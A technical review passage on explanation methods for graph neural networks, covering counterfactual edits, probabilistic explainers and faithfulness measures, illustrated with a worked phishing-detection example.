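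Yet these changes are often far from minimal. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that XPlore generally makes many edits, but argue that the edited graphs still resemble the originals when their embeddings are compared. The formulas may explain why there are so many edits. The mask value of a missing edge starts at 0 plus a little random noise, and the program includes an edge whenever its value is at least 0. Taken literally, this would insert about half of all missing edges before the search begins. If the label changed after so many insertions, we would learn little about what mattered in the original graph.

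Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, combine edge deletions with feature changes and leave out additions. Their loss is

prediction term + (1 − a) × edge changes + a × feature changes

where a can stay constant or change during the search. On CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers that cite one another, COMBINEX changed the label of every paper tested, while CF-GNNExplainer managed 10.8%. But the share of edges that COMBINEX changed was 0.000 to three decimal places, so feature changes did essentially all the work. A version that could change only features was just as successful, and it altered 0.1% of the feature values, compared with 3.1% for the standard version. On this dataset, then, the advantage came from allowing feature changes, and searching over edges at the same time added nothing.

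The choice of permitted edits can also determine which part of the graph the explanation identifies. In the phishing example, the score has to fall by 0.395. Lowering U's value by 1 lowers the score by 0.405, its path weight, so U needs to change by only about 0.98. H has a path weight of 0.045, so its value would have to fall by almost 8.8. If the distance is the total change in the starting values, the smallest feature edit therefore changes the URL, which is at the end of the path with the largest attention weight. But deleting the URL's edge raises the score to 4.94. These results don't conflict, because the feature edit describes a URL that looks less suspicious, while the deletion describes a domain with no URL.

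ATEX-CF, Zhang and colleagues' method, adds and deletes edges but leaves features unchanged. A graph with 1,000 nodes has about half a million possible edges, so the method first narrows the search. The candidates for deletion are edges near the target, and the candidates for addition come from GOttack, a program designed to make graph networks fail. Each candidate gets a value between −1 and 1. ATEX-CF adds the edge if the value is above 0.5 and deletes it if the value is below −0.5, with a budget limiting the number of edits. After the search, it tests undoing the edits one at a time, starting with the least important, and leaves out those it doesn't need.

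On the citation network Cora, with a budget of 20 and a cost of 1 per edit, ATEX-CF changed 70% of the predictions, using on average 0.77 additions and 1.01 deletions. When Zhang and colleagues raised the cost of an addition to 21, which put it beyond the budget, that share fell to 42%. Deletions alone therefore couldn't explain many of the predictions, at least with this search.

### Trying every relation type

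When a gradient search finds no counterfactual, it is unclear whether none exists or the search missed it. Yao and Zhao's method, RACE, removes this doubt for the narrower question of which edge types would have to be removed from a heterogeneous graph to change the network's prediction. It tries all 2^K combinations of the K edge types. Each run of the network tests one combination on every node at once, and the full search takes about ten seconds for ten types.

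If several combinations change the label, RACE picks the one with the fewest types, then the smallest share of the edges near the target, and then the largest change in the prediction. These tie-breaking rules are one answer to the objection that a counterfactual explanation may not be unique. Suppose the phishing example has five types of edge, which link emails to senders, emails to domains, senders to earlier emails, domains to URLs, and domains to hosts. Under RACE's rule of not rescaling, deleting any one of the five changes the label. RACE rejects the type that links senders to earlier emails because it has three edges, and picks the type that links emails to domains because deleting it gives the lowest score, 0.44. The result is unique and reproducible, but an analyst who saw only that type wouldn't know that deleting any of the other four would also change the label. Listing all five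 would be more informative when there are so few.

RACE found a deletion that changed the label for only 18% of correctly classified nodes on ACM, 34% on a graph derived from Cora, and 17% on ogbn-mag, another network of papers. It reports the others as having no solution. These datasets had only two edge types each, so the exhaustive search covered just three combinations. In a version of ogbn-mag with four types, the share rose to 27%.

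If an exhaustive search finds no counterfactual, the prediction stays the same whichever combination of edge types is removed. The node's own features, which RACE never changes, may be enough to determine it. Many flagged emails may be like this, because in *EvoMail* a language model that saw only the text did almost as well as the full detector. An evidence path for these emails would still include some edges.

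Deleting some edges can change the label even when deleting all of them does not. On ACM, deleting both types changed the label of 14% of the nodes, while some combination worked for 18%. Similarly, in the phishing example with rescaled weights, deleting the edge from H to D lowers the score to 0.89, but also deleting the edge from S to E raises it to 1.0, and the email counts as phishing again. A search that keeps deleting edges until the label changes, without trying smaller or different sets, can therefore miss solutions.

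After choosing the edge types, RACE deletes all edges of those types and restores them one at a time, as long as the label stays changed. It stops when restoring any single edge would bring back the original label. If the search reaches its limit on network runs first, RACE reports that the check is incomplete. The result contains no unnecessary edge, but it may not be the smallest set. For example, deleting both M2 and M3 from the sender's neighbours lowers the email's score to 0.305, and restoring either one raises it to 1.012. This pair passes the test, although deleting one edge elsewhere would have been enough. In cases small enough to check every set, RACE found a smallest set 85% of the time and a set one edge larger otherwise.

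For nodes without a solution at the level of edge types, RACE falls back on a learned mask. In total it changed 22.4% of predictions on ACM, 48.4% on the Cora graph and 18.2% on ogbn-mag. The strongest competitor, CF², which also requires the deleted edges to be sufficient for the original prediction, reached 21.6%, 45.8% and 16.8%. This lead is unreliable, because Yao and Zhao report that CF² gave very different results in runs that differed only in random ordering. It changed 21.6% and 27.6% of predictions on ACM, and 45.2% and 68.7% on the Cora graph, and the higher figures are better than RACE's. The stronger argument for RACE is that its answer about edge types is always the same for a given network and can be checked.

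### Edits that could really happen

A minimal edit may produce a graph that could not exist. In the phishing example, deleting the edge from H to D leaves a domain without a server, so no email could link to a working page there. Deleting the link from the email to the domain leaves an ordinary email. Both edits change one edge, so they score equally well under a distance that counts changed edges.

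In ATEX-CF, Zhang and colleagues add to the loss a penalty for implausible edits. For each node, it adds the change in the number of edges, divided by the original number plus one, to the change in how connected the node's neighbours are to one another. Deleting the edge from D to E reduces E's edges from two to one and D's from three to two, for a penalty of 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58. Deleting the edge from H to D gives a penalty of 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, because H loses its only edge. The more realistic edit therefore gets the lower penalty, but the calculation uses only edges and no information about domains or servers. In a comparison of ten methods on six datasets, ATEX-CF had the best average rank, 2.40, ahead of CF-GNNExplainer at 4.67. The ranking used five measures, including plausibility, and ATEX-CF was the only method built to optimise the plausibility penalty.

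An edit can also change the label because the edited graph is unlike any the network was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. In the experiment with trees and cycles, De Sanctis and colleagues plotted the embeddings of trees that each method had edited until the network classified them as cycles. CF-GNNExplainer's edited graphs still lay among the trees, while XPlore's lay among the cycles. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that XPlore reduces the problem but does not solve it, and they expect it to be worse for networks that have captured the training data poorly.

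In *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain a node's classification by searching the existing data for the most similar node that the network put in a different class, rather than by editing the graph. In a dataset of German credit applicants, for example, the network approved one applicant and rejected another with similar features and connections. For a flagged email, the explanation would be a similar real email that the detector let through.

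To measure similarity, they repeatedly mix each node's features with those of its neighbours:

new features of v = a × features of v + (1 − a) × average over the neighbours u of ( similarity of v and u × features of u )

They do this once for each layer of the network, add up the results for each node, and compare the two totals. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It ignores their overall scale, so a domain with features (1, 2) and one with features (10, 20) count as identical, which could be a serious omission if the features are, say, counts of spam reports.

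A real email is a realistic counterfactual, but it may differ from the flagged one in several ways at once, and the comparison doesn't show which difference changed the label. The similarity formula doesn't account for which features the network uses. Identifying the difference that mattered would require changing them one by one and rerunning the network, which means using edited graphs again. Qiu and colleagues also found that the network was much less accurate on the most similar pairs than on others, because these nodes tend to lie close to the boundary between classes. The email that got through may therefore be a phishing email that the detector missed. Such pairs are useful for finding a detector's mistakes, but an analyst shouldn't treat the unflagged email as an example of a legitimate one.

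### Explanations and attacks

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. An attacker has a limited number of edits and looks for those that maximise the model's error, while a counterfactual method looks for the fewest edits that change the model's prediction. The same edit can solve both problems, which raises the question of whether a counterfactual explanation is anything more than a successful attack.

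Bajaj and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial attacks, because attacks aim only to change the prediction and may not explain the original one. RCExplainer's further requirements reflect this difference. The deleted edges must support the original prediction when they are the only edges kept, and the explanation should stay the same for similar graphs. Methods whose loss contains only a prediction term and a distance term lack these requirements, so they are more open to the objection that they may change a prediction without explaining it.

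Zhang and colleagues see the similarity as an advantage, and hypothesise that the edges an attacker would add resemble those in a counterfactual explanation. Nettack, one of two attack programs in their comparison, was better than CF-GNNExplainer at changing predictions, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.7, but ranked near the bottom for the number of edits and for plausibility. Explanations therefore have to be distinguished from attacks by the size and realism of the edit, rather than by success at changing the label.

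An edit's value as an explanation also depends on whether it removes or adds something. Deleting the link from D to E in the phishing example removes a neighbour that contributed 0.855 to the score, so it identifies evidence the network used. An edit could instead add a link from the email to a well-known bank with a value of −1. If this new neighbour receives 18% of the attention, the score becomes 0.82 × 1.295 − 0.18 = 0.88, and the detector lets the email through. All the suspicious evidence is still there, but the new link reduces its weight. This edit reveals a weakness in the detector but does little to explain why it flagged the original email.

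The difference matters in practice for a spam filter. A sender can't easily change a domain's registration date, but can add a link to a bank in seconds. An explanation based on this edit would help whoever maintains the detector, but should not reach the sender. Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own work, since others could adapt some of its ideas to improve attacks.

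## How do probabilistic methods explain a prediction with many subgraphs?

A prediction can have several good explanations, and a search that returns one path or one edit leaves out the rest. In the phishing example, deleting either of two edges changed the label. Probabilistic methods use probabilities instead of giving a single answer, but they differ in what the probabilities describe. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer give each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation. GFlowExplainer samples whole subgraphs. PGM-Explainer produces a statistical model of how the nodes and the prediction depend on one another, not a distribution over subgraphs.

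### Four sufficient paths

We can test whether each full-length path in the phishing example is sufficient by deleting every edge outside it and scaling the remaining weights up to 1. Each node on the path then has only one input, so the score of the email (E) equals the value at the start of the path. A score above 0.9 still means phishing.

| Path kept alone | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| E, domain (D), host (H) | 10 | Phishing |
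| E, sender (S), earlier email M2 | 2 | Phishing |
| E, S, earlier email M3 | 2 | Phishing |
| E, D, URL (U) | 1 | Phishing |
| E, S, earlier email M1 | −1 | Legitimate |

Four of the five paths preserve the label, and the greedy path, which ends at M1, does not. A uniform distribution over these four sufficient paths gives each a probability of 1/4 and the greedy path 0. This distribution is an illustration, and none of the methods below would output it. It also depends on rescaling the weights, because without rescaling, a path's score is just its contribution, which is at most 0.45, so no path would be sufficient by itself.

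The distribution shows an analyst that the host, the URL and two earlier emails each support the flag. Each path's probability of 1/4 reflects only the decision to treat the four paths equally. All four pass the test, so 1/4 is not the chance that a path is right, and someone who reads it as weak evidence could be badly wrong. In other methods, a probability may reflect how well a subgraph preserves the prediction, or where training happened to stop.

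### What edge probabilities lose

Large graphs have far too many subgraphs to list. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer therefore store one probability p(e) for each edge and treat the edges as independent:

P(subgraph) = product over the kept edges of p(e) × product over the dropped edges of ( 1 − p(e) )

The uniform distribution over the four sufficient paths shows what this loses. Under this distribution, the edges from S and D to E each appear half the time, the edges from M2, M3, U and H each appear a quarter of the time, and the edge from M1 never appears. If we draw every edge independently with these probabilities, we get exactly one of the four paths only about 10.5% of the time. About 61% of the draws contain no complete path to the email, for example because they include the edge from U to D but not the edge from D to E.

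Edge probabilities also can't show whether two edges are alternatives or are needed together. Suppose the sender's edge and the URL's edge each have a probability of 1/2. Either edge might be sufficient, with half of the explanations containing one and half containing the other. Or the detector might need both, with half of the explanations containing the pair and the other half containing an attachment. These two probabilities are the same in both cases, but an analyst would want to know whether the sender alone was enough.

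### GNNExplainer's objective

GNNExplainer learns an edge mask for one prediction at a time. Ying and colleagues derive it from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the label and G_S is a candidate subgraph, the aim is to maximise

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H is entropy, which is 0 when the network is certain of a label and highest when it considers all labels equally likely. The network is already trained, so H(Y) is constant, and maximising the mutual information amounts to minimising

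H(Y | G = G_S) = − sum over the labels c of P(Y = c | G_S) × log P(Y = c | G_S)

Low entropy means the network is confident, but not necessarily in the original label. Suppose a sigmoid function turns the email's score minus 0.9 into a probability of phishing. Keeping only the path from U gives a probability of 0.52 and an entropy of 0.69, while keeping only the path from M1 gives 0.13 and 0.39. Minimizing entropy therefore favors the path from M1, which makes the network fairly confident that the email is legitimate.

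Because there are too many subgraphs to try, Ying and colleagues minimise the average entropy over a distribution of subgraphs, and they make the edges independent so that the distribution needs only one number per edge. Even this average is expensive to compute. They therefore replace it with the entropy on one average graph, in which each edge has a weight equal to its probability:

average over G_S of H(Y | G = G_S) → H(Y | G = average of G_S)

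Ying and colleagues justify this step by Jensen's inequality and describe the right-hand side as an upper bound on the left if the entropy is convex. But a convex function's value at the average is never higher than the average of its values. The right-hand side would therefore be a lower bound, and making it small does not guarantee that the average is small. They acknowledge that convexity doesn't hold for neural networks, but defend the shortcut because it often led to good explanations in their experiments.

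The loss for explaining a predicted label is simpler than the derivation suggests:

loss = − log P( original label | graph with each edge multiplied by its mask value ) + a × sum of the mask values + b × entropy of the mask values

Here a and b set the strength of two penalties. The first term contains the original label, which fixes the problem with M1. The second term favours small explanations, and the third favours mask values close to 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, and the program then removes the edges with low mask values and returns the rest.

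So the result is a single subgraph, even though the derivation starts from a distribution. The entropy penalty pushes towards this outcome because it is lowest when all the probability is on one subgraph. In the phishing example with rescaling, the first term is lowest when only the path from H is left, since no other input can raise the score to 10. A mask that reached this minimum would leave out the other three sufficient paths. If an edge ended training with a value of 0.7, this would not mean it appears in 70% of good explanations.

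Ying and colleagues argue that the explanation tends to be connected, because an edge that can't pass messages to the target can't affect the prediction. The argument is good when applied to a finished mask, since the size penalty removes useless edges. It doesn't apply to random draws from the edge probabilities. In the example above, most of those draws contained no complete path.

### Following the sign of the gradient

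He and colleagues also examined how this optimisation affects each edge. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the network's output for the predicted label changes as the edge's weight increases. With two labels, if the gradient is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, increasing the weight always makes the original label more probable, so the best mask value is 1. If the gradient is always negative, the best value is 0. The gradient's size doesn't affect the best value. In a network with one linear layer that sums its messages, the gradient's sign never changes, so the best explanation contains exactly the edges that contribute positively.

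This suggests a much simpler explainer that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. He and colleagues compared its masks with GNNExplainer's by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two masks are proportional. In their Negative Evidence task, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which ten are red, ten blue and the rest grey, and a one-layer linear network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The average similarity was 0.998 on this task and 0.847 on the infection task that they also used to test their path search. Neither mask has negative values, so their similarity can be fairly high even if they share only some edges. A score of 0.847 therefore shows substantial but incomplete agreement.

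The Negative Evidence task also shows that GNNExplainer does not distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant edges. If a node has mostly red neighbours, an edge to a blue neighbour counts against the prediction and an edge to a grey one has no effect, but GNNExplainer gives both a value of about 0. The blue edge gets this value because its gradient is negative, and the grey edge because of the size penalty. In the phishing example, an analyst similarly could not tell that M1 had lowered the score.

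He and colleagues propose running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as its target, so that it keeps the evidence against the original prediction. When they subtracted the second mask from the first, the result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients. This recovers the negative evidence, but a single backward pass would have provided the gradients with much less computation.

He and colleagues tested how often the sign stays the same in realistic networks by lowering edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 on eight real datasets. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign when the task was to classify nodes, as in the email example, but almost all of them did when the task was to classify whole graphs. They suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties may explain why its masks still resembled the simple rule in graph classification. Their theory mostly covers linear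 networks and treats each edge separately, so it doesn't rule out that GNNExplainer sometimes captures interactions between edges that the signs miss.

### PGExplainer's learned sampler

GNNExplainer has to train a new mask for every email. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network that outputs edge probabilities for any prediction. For an edge between nodes i and j, and a target node v, it computes

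ω(i, j) = small network( [ z(i), z(j), z(v) ] )

where z is a node's final representation in the network they want to explain. Including z(v) allows the same edge to be important for one email and unimportant for another. A sigmoid turns ω into the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. Once the small network has learned from a set of emails, it can explain a new one without further training.

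PGExplainer also samples graphs during training rather than using one average graph. As with CF-GNNExplainer's threshold, keeping or dropping an edge gives no useful gradient, so Luo and colleagues use a smooth substitute. For each edge, the program draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

sigmoid( ( log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω ) / τ )

For example, if the edge's probability is 0.75, then ω is log 3, or about 1.10. With ε = 0.3 and a temperature τ of 1, the weight is 0.56. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the weight to 0.93. With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the weight is 0.05. As τ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 whenever ε is above 0.25 and 0 whenever it is below, so the program keeps the edge 75% of the time. Higher temperatures make the gradients smoother, but the network receives more edges with weights between 0 and 1.

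The main part of the loss compares the network's predictions on the sampled graphs with its original prediction:

loss = average over the sampled graphs of ( − sum over the labels c of P(c | original graph) × log P(c | sampled graph) )

Unlike GNNExplainer's loss for a predicted label, this rewards a sampled graph for reproducing the original probabilities, not for making the label as probable as possible. The difference matters for the phishing example, where the network gives the whole graph only a 0.60 probability of phishing:

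| Path kept alone | Probability of phishing | GNNExplainer's prediction term | PGExplainer's prediction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| From H | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 3.66 |
| From M2 or M3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| From U | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| From M1 | 0.13 | 2.04 | 1.27 |

The path from H scores best of the five under GNNExplainer's prediction term and worst under PGExplainer's, below even the path that changes the label. With H alone, the network gives the label a probability close to 1, which is a poor match for the original prediction of 0.60. PGExplainer's term is better suited to explaining why the network's confidence was low, and GNNExplainer's to finding the strongest evidence for the label.

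Luo and colleagues treat the edge probabilities as the explanation, but if a user wants a subgraph, PGExplainer returns the highest-ranked edges. For an email with two alternative explanations, those edges might include half of each.

### Sampling whole subgraphs

To keep track of which edges belong together, a sampler must take its earlier choices into account. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a sampler that does this, called GFlowExplainer. It starts with the target node and adds one neighbouring node at a time until it stops or reaches a size limit, so every subgraph it produces is connected. In the phishing example, only 45 of the 128 sets of edges form a single piece attached to the email, and the sampler skips the rest.

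The sampler is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. The name comes from an analogy with water. Water enters at the starting node, splits at every choice of the next node, and leaves through the finished subgraphs, each of which drains an amount equal to its reward. The sampler chooses each step in proportion to the flow:

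P(next step) = flow along that step / total flow through the current subgraph

If the flows balance everywhere, then

P(finished subgraph) = its reward / sum of all rewards

The reward is the exponential of the negative prediction loss, so it is high when the subgraph reproduces the prediction well. In the simplest case, the loss is the negative logarithm of the original label's probability, so the reward is that probability. The table shows how a balanced sampler would then choose among the five full-length paths in the phishing example.

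| Path | Reward | First step | Second step | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, D, H | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| E, S, M2 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| E, S, M3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| E, D, U | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| E, S, M1 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Like greedy tracing, this procedure moves away from the email one step at a time. But the flow into S already reflects the rewards of the paths beyond it, and the sampler can still choose D. The greedy path gets 4% rather than 0, because the reward falls gradually instead of dropping to zero when the label changes. (GFlowExplainer itself would sample from all connected subgraphs up to the size limit, not just from these five.)

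Larger subgraphs add a complication. The sampler can reach the subgraph of E, S and D by adding S first or D first, while it can reach E, S and M2 only by adding S first. If it gave each order a probability proportional to the reward, it would produce the first subgraph twice as often as it should. GFlowExplainer avoids this by adding up the flow from every subgraph that could have come one step earlier. Training minimises

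( flow in − flow out )²

summed over the subgraphs the sampler visits, with the reward in place of the flow out for a finished subgraph. To find the possible earlier subgraphs, the program has to know which nodes it could remove without breaking the current one apart. Li and colleagues store this information in a table and update it whenever they add a node, which is faster than checking the whole subgraph again.

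*XInsight* (2023), which describes another explainer based on GFlowNets, gives an equivalent condition for a whole sequence of steps:

Z × product of the forward probabilities = reward × product of the backward probabilities

The total flow, Z, is 3.16. A backward probability is the chance that a subgraph came from a particular earlier one. Each path in the table has only one possible order, so its backward probabilities are 1. For the path from H, 0.48 × 0.66 therefore equals the path's reward divided by Z.

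GFlowExplainer limits the size of a subgraph, but its reward has no penalty for unnecessary nodes below that limit. An analyst may therefore see many versions of the same explanation with different irrelevant nodes attached. Li and colleagues tested how well its subgraphs matched patterns planted in the data. That test doesn't measure whether the sampler finds several distinct explanations or gives them the right probabilities, which are the main advantages of producing a distribution instead of a single answer.

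### PGM-Explainer's dependence model

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses probability differently. It treats the graph neural network as a black box, randomly changes some of the nodes' features, and records when the predictions change. It then fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and arrows with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

For each trial, the program changes every node's features with a fixed probability, by default replacing them with the average over all nodes. When the task is to classify nodes, it records for each node whether it changed that node's features and whether the prediction for that node changed significantly. Next, it uses statistical tests to discard variables that seem unrelated to the target. Finally, it searches for the Bayesian network with the highest score:

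score = log-likelihood of the recorded trials − ( log n / 2 ) × number of parameters

where n is the number of trials. The second term penalises complicated models.

A simplified version of the phishing example shows what such a model can express. Suppose the average value in a large mailbox is 0, the program replaces each of the five starting values with a probability of 1/2, and the attention weights stay fixed. There are 32 equally likely combinations, and the email remains flagged in eight of them, or 25%. This share depends strongly on U and H together:

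| Original values kept | Share of trials in which the email stays flagged |
|---|---|
| Both U and H | 75% |
| U only | 12.5% |
| H only | 12.5% |
| Neither | 0% |

One score for each node would not show this interaction. M1 is also evidence against flagging the email, since the email stays flagged in 31% of the trials that replace M1's value but only 19% of those that keep it.

These percentages describe how often something happens across a particular set of altered inputs, not the network's confidence or the probabilities of explanatory subgraphs. In Vu and Thai's example, the probability that a node keeps its predicted role is 47.2% without information about its neighbours. It rises to 65.8% given the prediction for one neighbour and whether the program changed that neighbour's features. Altering the inputs at a different rate could give different numbers.

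The explanation also depends on the replacement value. If the average covered only the five starting values in the example, it would be 2.8. Replacing H's value would then lower the score to 0.971, which is still labeled phishing, and replacing any other value would raise the score. No trial would change the label, so PGM-Explainer would have nothing to model, even though H contributes more to the score than any other node.

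Vu and Thai prove that their selection step keeps every variable needed to capture the statistical information about the target. The proof assumes that some Bayesian network perfectly represents the independence relations among the variables. It also concerns the distribution the trials are drawn from, so tests on a limited number of trials can still miss a weak dependence. Because the trials change features but not edges, the resulting model doesn't show which route the information took to the email.

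### Attention as a sampling distribution

An attention mechanism can itself define a distribution over subgraphs. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduces one such mechanism, GSAT, designed for classifying whole graphs. In GSAT, an edge's weight is the probability that the network keeps it in a random draw, rather than its message's share of the total, so an edge with a weight of 0.6 is kept in 60% of draws. The probabilities at a node don't have to sum to 1, so one edge can become more important without making its neighbours less so. The draws are independent given the input graph, so the probability that a whole path survives is the product of its edges' probabilities. The exact path search from earlier in the report could therefore find the path most likely to survive.

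During training, GSAT draws a subgraph, predicts the label from it, and minimises

prediction loss + β × sum over the edges of [ p log( p / r ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − r) ) ]

where p is an edge's probability and r is a default, usually 0.7. The second term is an information penalty. With r = 0.7, it is 0 for an edge with p = 0.7, 0.36 for an edge the network always keeps, and 1.20 for an edge it always drops. Edges that don't matter for the label therefore stay near 0.7, while the prediction loss pushes the important ones towards 1. A single draw still contains about 70% of the unimportant edges, so it would be a poor explanation. Miao and colleagues rank the edges by p instead, which again reduces the distribution to a list of edge scores.

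The random draws were essential to GSAT's results. When Miao and colleagues replaced them with fixed weights equal to p, the explanations matched known patterns in the data much worse, and the drop was larger than when they removed the information penalty. Random draws force the network to make predictions without some of the graph's edges, so it learns to handle incomplete graphs. This reduces distribution shift for the graphs the sampler produces.

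Miao and colleagues criticise post-hoc explainers for searching through subgraphs that the network never learned to handle. On Mutag, a dataset of molecules, PGExplainer found good explanations in the first five to ten rounds of training. Further training lowered its loss but made the explanations match the known chemical groups much less closely. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about chemistry, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were unfaithful to the network, which may not have relied on those groups. GSAT trains or fine-tunes the network that makes the predictions, so it isn't a post-hoc method.

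Miao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their objective finds the subgraph that determines the label, even when other parts of the graph correlate with the label in the training data. But the proof assumes that the relationship between subgraph and label is invertible, so that one could recover the subgraph from the label once the noise is removed. Phishing is unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because a new domain, a forged sender and a disguised attachment can each lead to the same label.

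Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, analyse how well such attention-based models represent an average over subgraphs. They use a multilinear extension, which for independent edges is

F(p) = sum over all subgraphs of ( prediction on the subgraph × probability of the subgraph )

This is the average prediction over random draws. A network that multiplies each message by p needs only one run, but it may give a different result. In the phishing example, suppose the edges from S and D to E both have a probability of 0.5. If the network rescales its weights, halving both changes nothing, so a single run gives the original score of 1.295. The random draws have four equally likely outcomes:

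| Edges drawn | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.295 | Phishing |
| D to E only | 1.9 | Phishing |
| S to E only | 0.8 | Legitimate |
| Neither | 0 | Legitimate |

The email is legitimate in half of the draws, which the single run doesn't show. The two calculations can differ in a deeper network even without rescaling or nonlinear functions. Suppose a message crosses an edge and later returns across it, and one draw decides whether the edge is present in both directions. If p is 0.5, the single run multiplies the message by 0.5 twice, leaving 0.25 of it. In the random draws, the edge is present both times or absent both times, so an average of 0.5 of the message remains.

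According to Chen and colleagues, a model must approximate this average accurately to extract the right subgraph, and existing models give worse explanations because they fail to do so. Their alternative, GMT, provably approximates the average better. They report improvements of up to 10% over the best earlier models, in both interpretability and accuracy on new data, across 12 benchmarks.

However, *MetaGMT* (Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GMT can still produce explanations based on spurious correlations. Better averaging alone can't prevent this. If every phishing email in the training data came from one mail server, a network could learn to rely on the edge to that server, and an accurate average would correctly give that edge a high probability.

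## What evidence is there that attention paths are faithful?

No published study appears to have tested whether evidence paths traced through attention weights are faithful to the network. *EvoMail* reports how highly experts rated its explanations, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Other researchers have tested attention on single edges and on whole meta-paths. Their results are useful, but a traced path can be wrong even if most of the weights are informative, because one bad step limits where all the later steps can go.

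### What the experts rated

*EvoMail* scores each system's "cognitive interpretability" from 0 to 1, based on experts' ratings of how coherent, relevant and auditable its explanations are. The full detector scored 0.70. The best baseline, which combines several kinds of input in an intermediate layer, scored 0.56.

These numbers are hard to interpret. *EvoMail* doesn't report how many experts there were, how much they agreed, or whether they knew which system had produced each explanation. The baselines include naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier with no graph or attention, and it is unclear what the experts saw when they rated it 0.40.

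The ratings also track accuracy closely, rising at every step but one when the nine systems are ordered from least to most accurate. They also track accuracy among the versions of *EvoMail* with a component removed, where the least accurate version has the lowest rating, 0.44. More accurate detectors may have better explanations, but experts may also just prefer explanations of correct answers. That preference would also raise the ratings of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights sensible words whenever it is right.

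A second score, "structured temporal consistency", measures how well the attention traces align over time. This is a form of stability, and a stable path can still be unfaithful. The main text of *EvoMail* reports no experiment that reruns the detector after removing a path or keeping only that path.

### How to measure faithfulness

The most common measure is fidelity, which puts numbers on necessity and sufficiency. If f is the network's probability for the label it originally predicted, then

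fidelity by removal = f(whole graph) − f(graph without the explanation)

fidelity by retention = f(whole graph) − f(explanation alone)

Removing a faithful explanation should hurt the prediction, and keeping only the explanation should not. Fidelity by removal should therefore be high and fidelity by retention low. (Some papers report 1 minus the retention figure, so that higher is better for both.)

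In the phishing example, the network gives the whole graph a 0.60 probability of phishing if we again apply a sigmoid to the score minus 0.9. The table compares the greedy path with the path that has the largest product of attention weights. We rescale the weights after each deletion.

| Path | Fidelity by removal | Fidelity by retention |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: email (E), sender (S), earlier email (M1) | −0.13 | 0.47 |
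| Largest product: E, domain (D), URL (U) | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The greedy path fails both tests, and its negative figure for removal means that the network becomes more confident without it.

Many studies count changed labels instead of measuring probabilities. This is easier to interpret but loses detail, because a path that leaves the probability of phishing at 0.52 counts the same as one that leaves it at 0.99. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes an alternative that compares the network's probabilities for all labels before and after the change.

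Papers also differ in how they combine the two fidelities. The characterization score, which the same paper uses, is a weighted harmonic mean of fidelity by removal and 1 minus fidelity by retention, so an explanation has to do well on both to score highly. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) subtracts one fidelity from the other and averages the result over explanations of different sizes. Larger explanations usually preserve a prediction more easily, so a fair comparison of paths needs paths of equal length.

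Another way to test faithfulness is to score every edge, perturb the edges one at a time, and correlate the scores with the resulting changes in the output. This tests every edge's score, whereas fidelity tests only the edges selected as the explanation.

Researchers can also create data from a known rule and check whether the explanation recovers the edges that the rule uses. They usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge used by the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen edge the rule doesn't use. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Recovering the rule's edges is evidence of faithfulness only if the network learned that rule and not a shortcut.

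*Theseus in the Graph* (2026), a paper on finding answers by moving through a graph, compares whole paths by edit distance, which is the number of edges one must insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted path into the reference path. If the true path in the phishing example were E, D, U, the path E, D, H, which ends at the host (H), would have a distance of 1, and the greedy path a distance of 2. When there are several valid reference paths, the measure uses the closest one.

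### Distribution shift

Keeping only one path leaves a graph with two edges, and the training data may not have included such a graph. If the network's prediction changes, the path may have lacked important evidence, or the network may handle tiny graphs badly. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* notes that evaluations often neglect this problem.

Fidelity tests that remove the explanation from the graph can be less reliable than tests that keep only the explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) studies networks that learn to select a subgraph as their explanation and make predictions from it. Such a network is trained to predict from explanations, but not from the graph that remains after an explanation is removed. A low fidelity score on a removal test may therefore reflect poor generalisation instead of a poor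 explanation. Light retraining of the classifier reduced the problem, which supports this interpretation.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) lists several other corrections. GInX-Eval retrains the network on the altered graphs, while Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity randomise the alterations or fine-tune the network on them.
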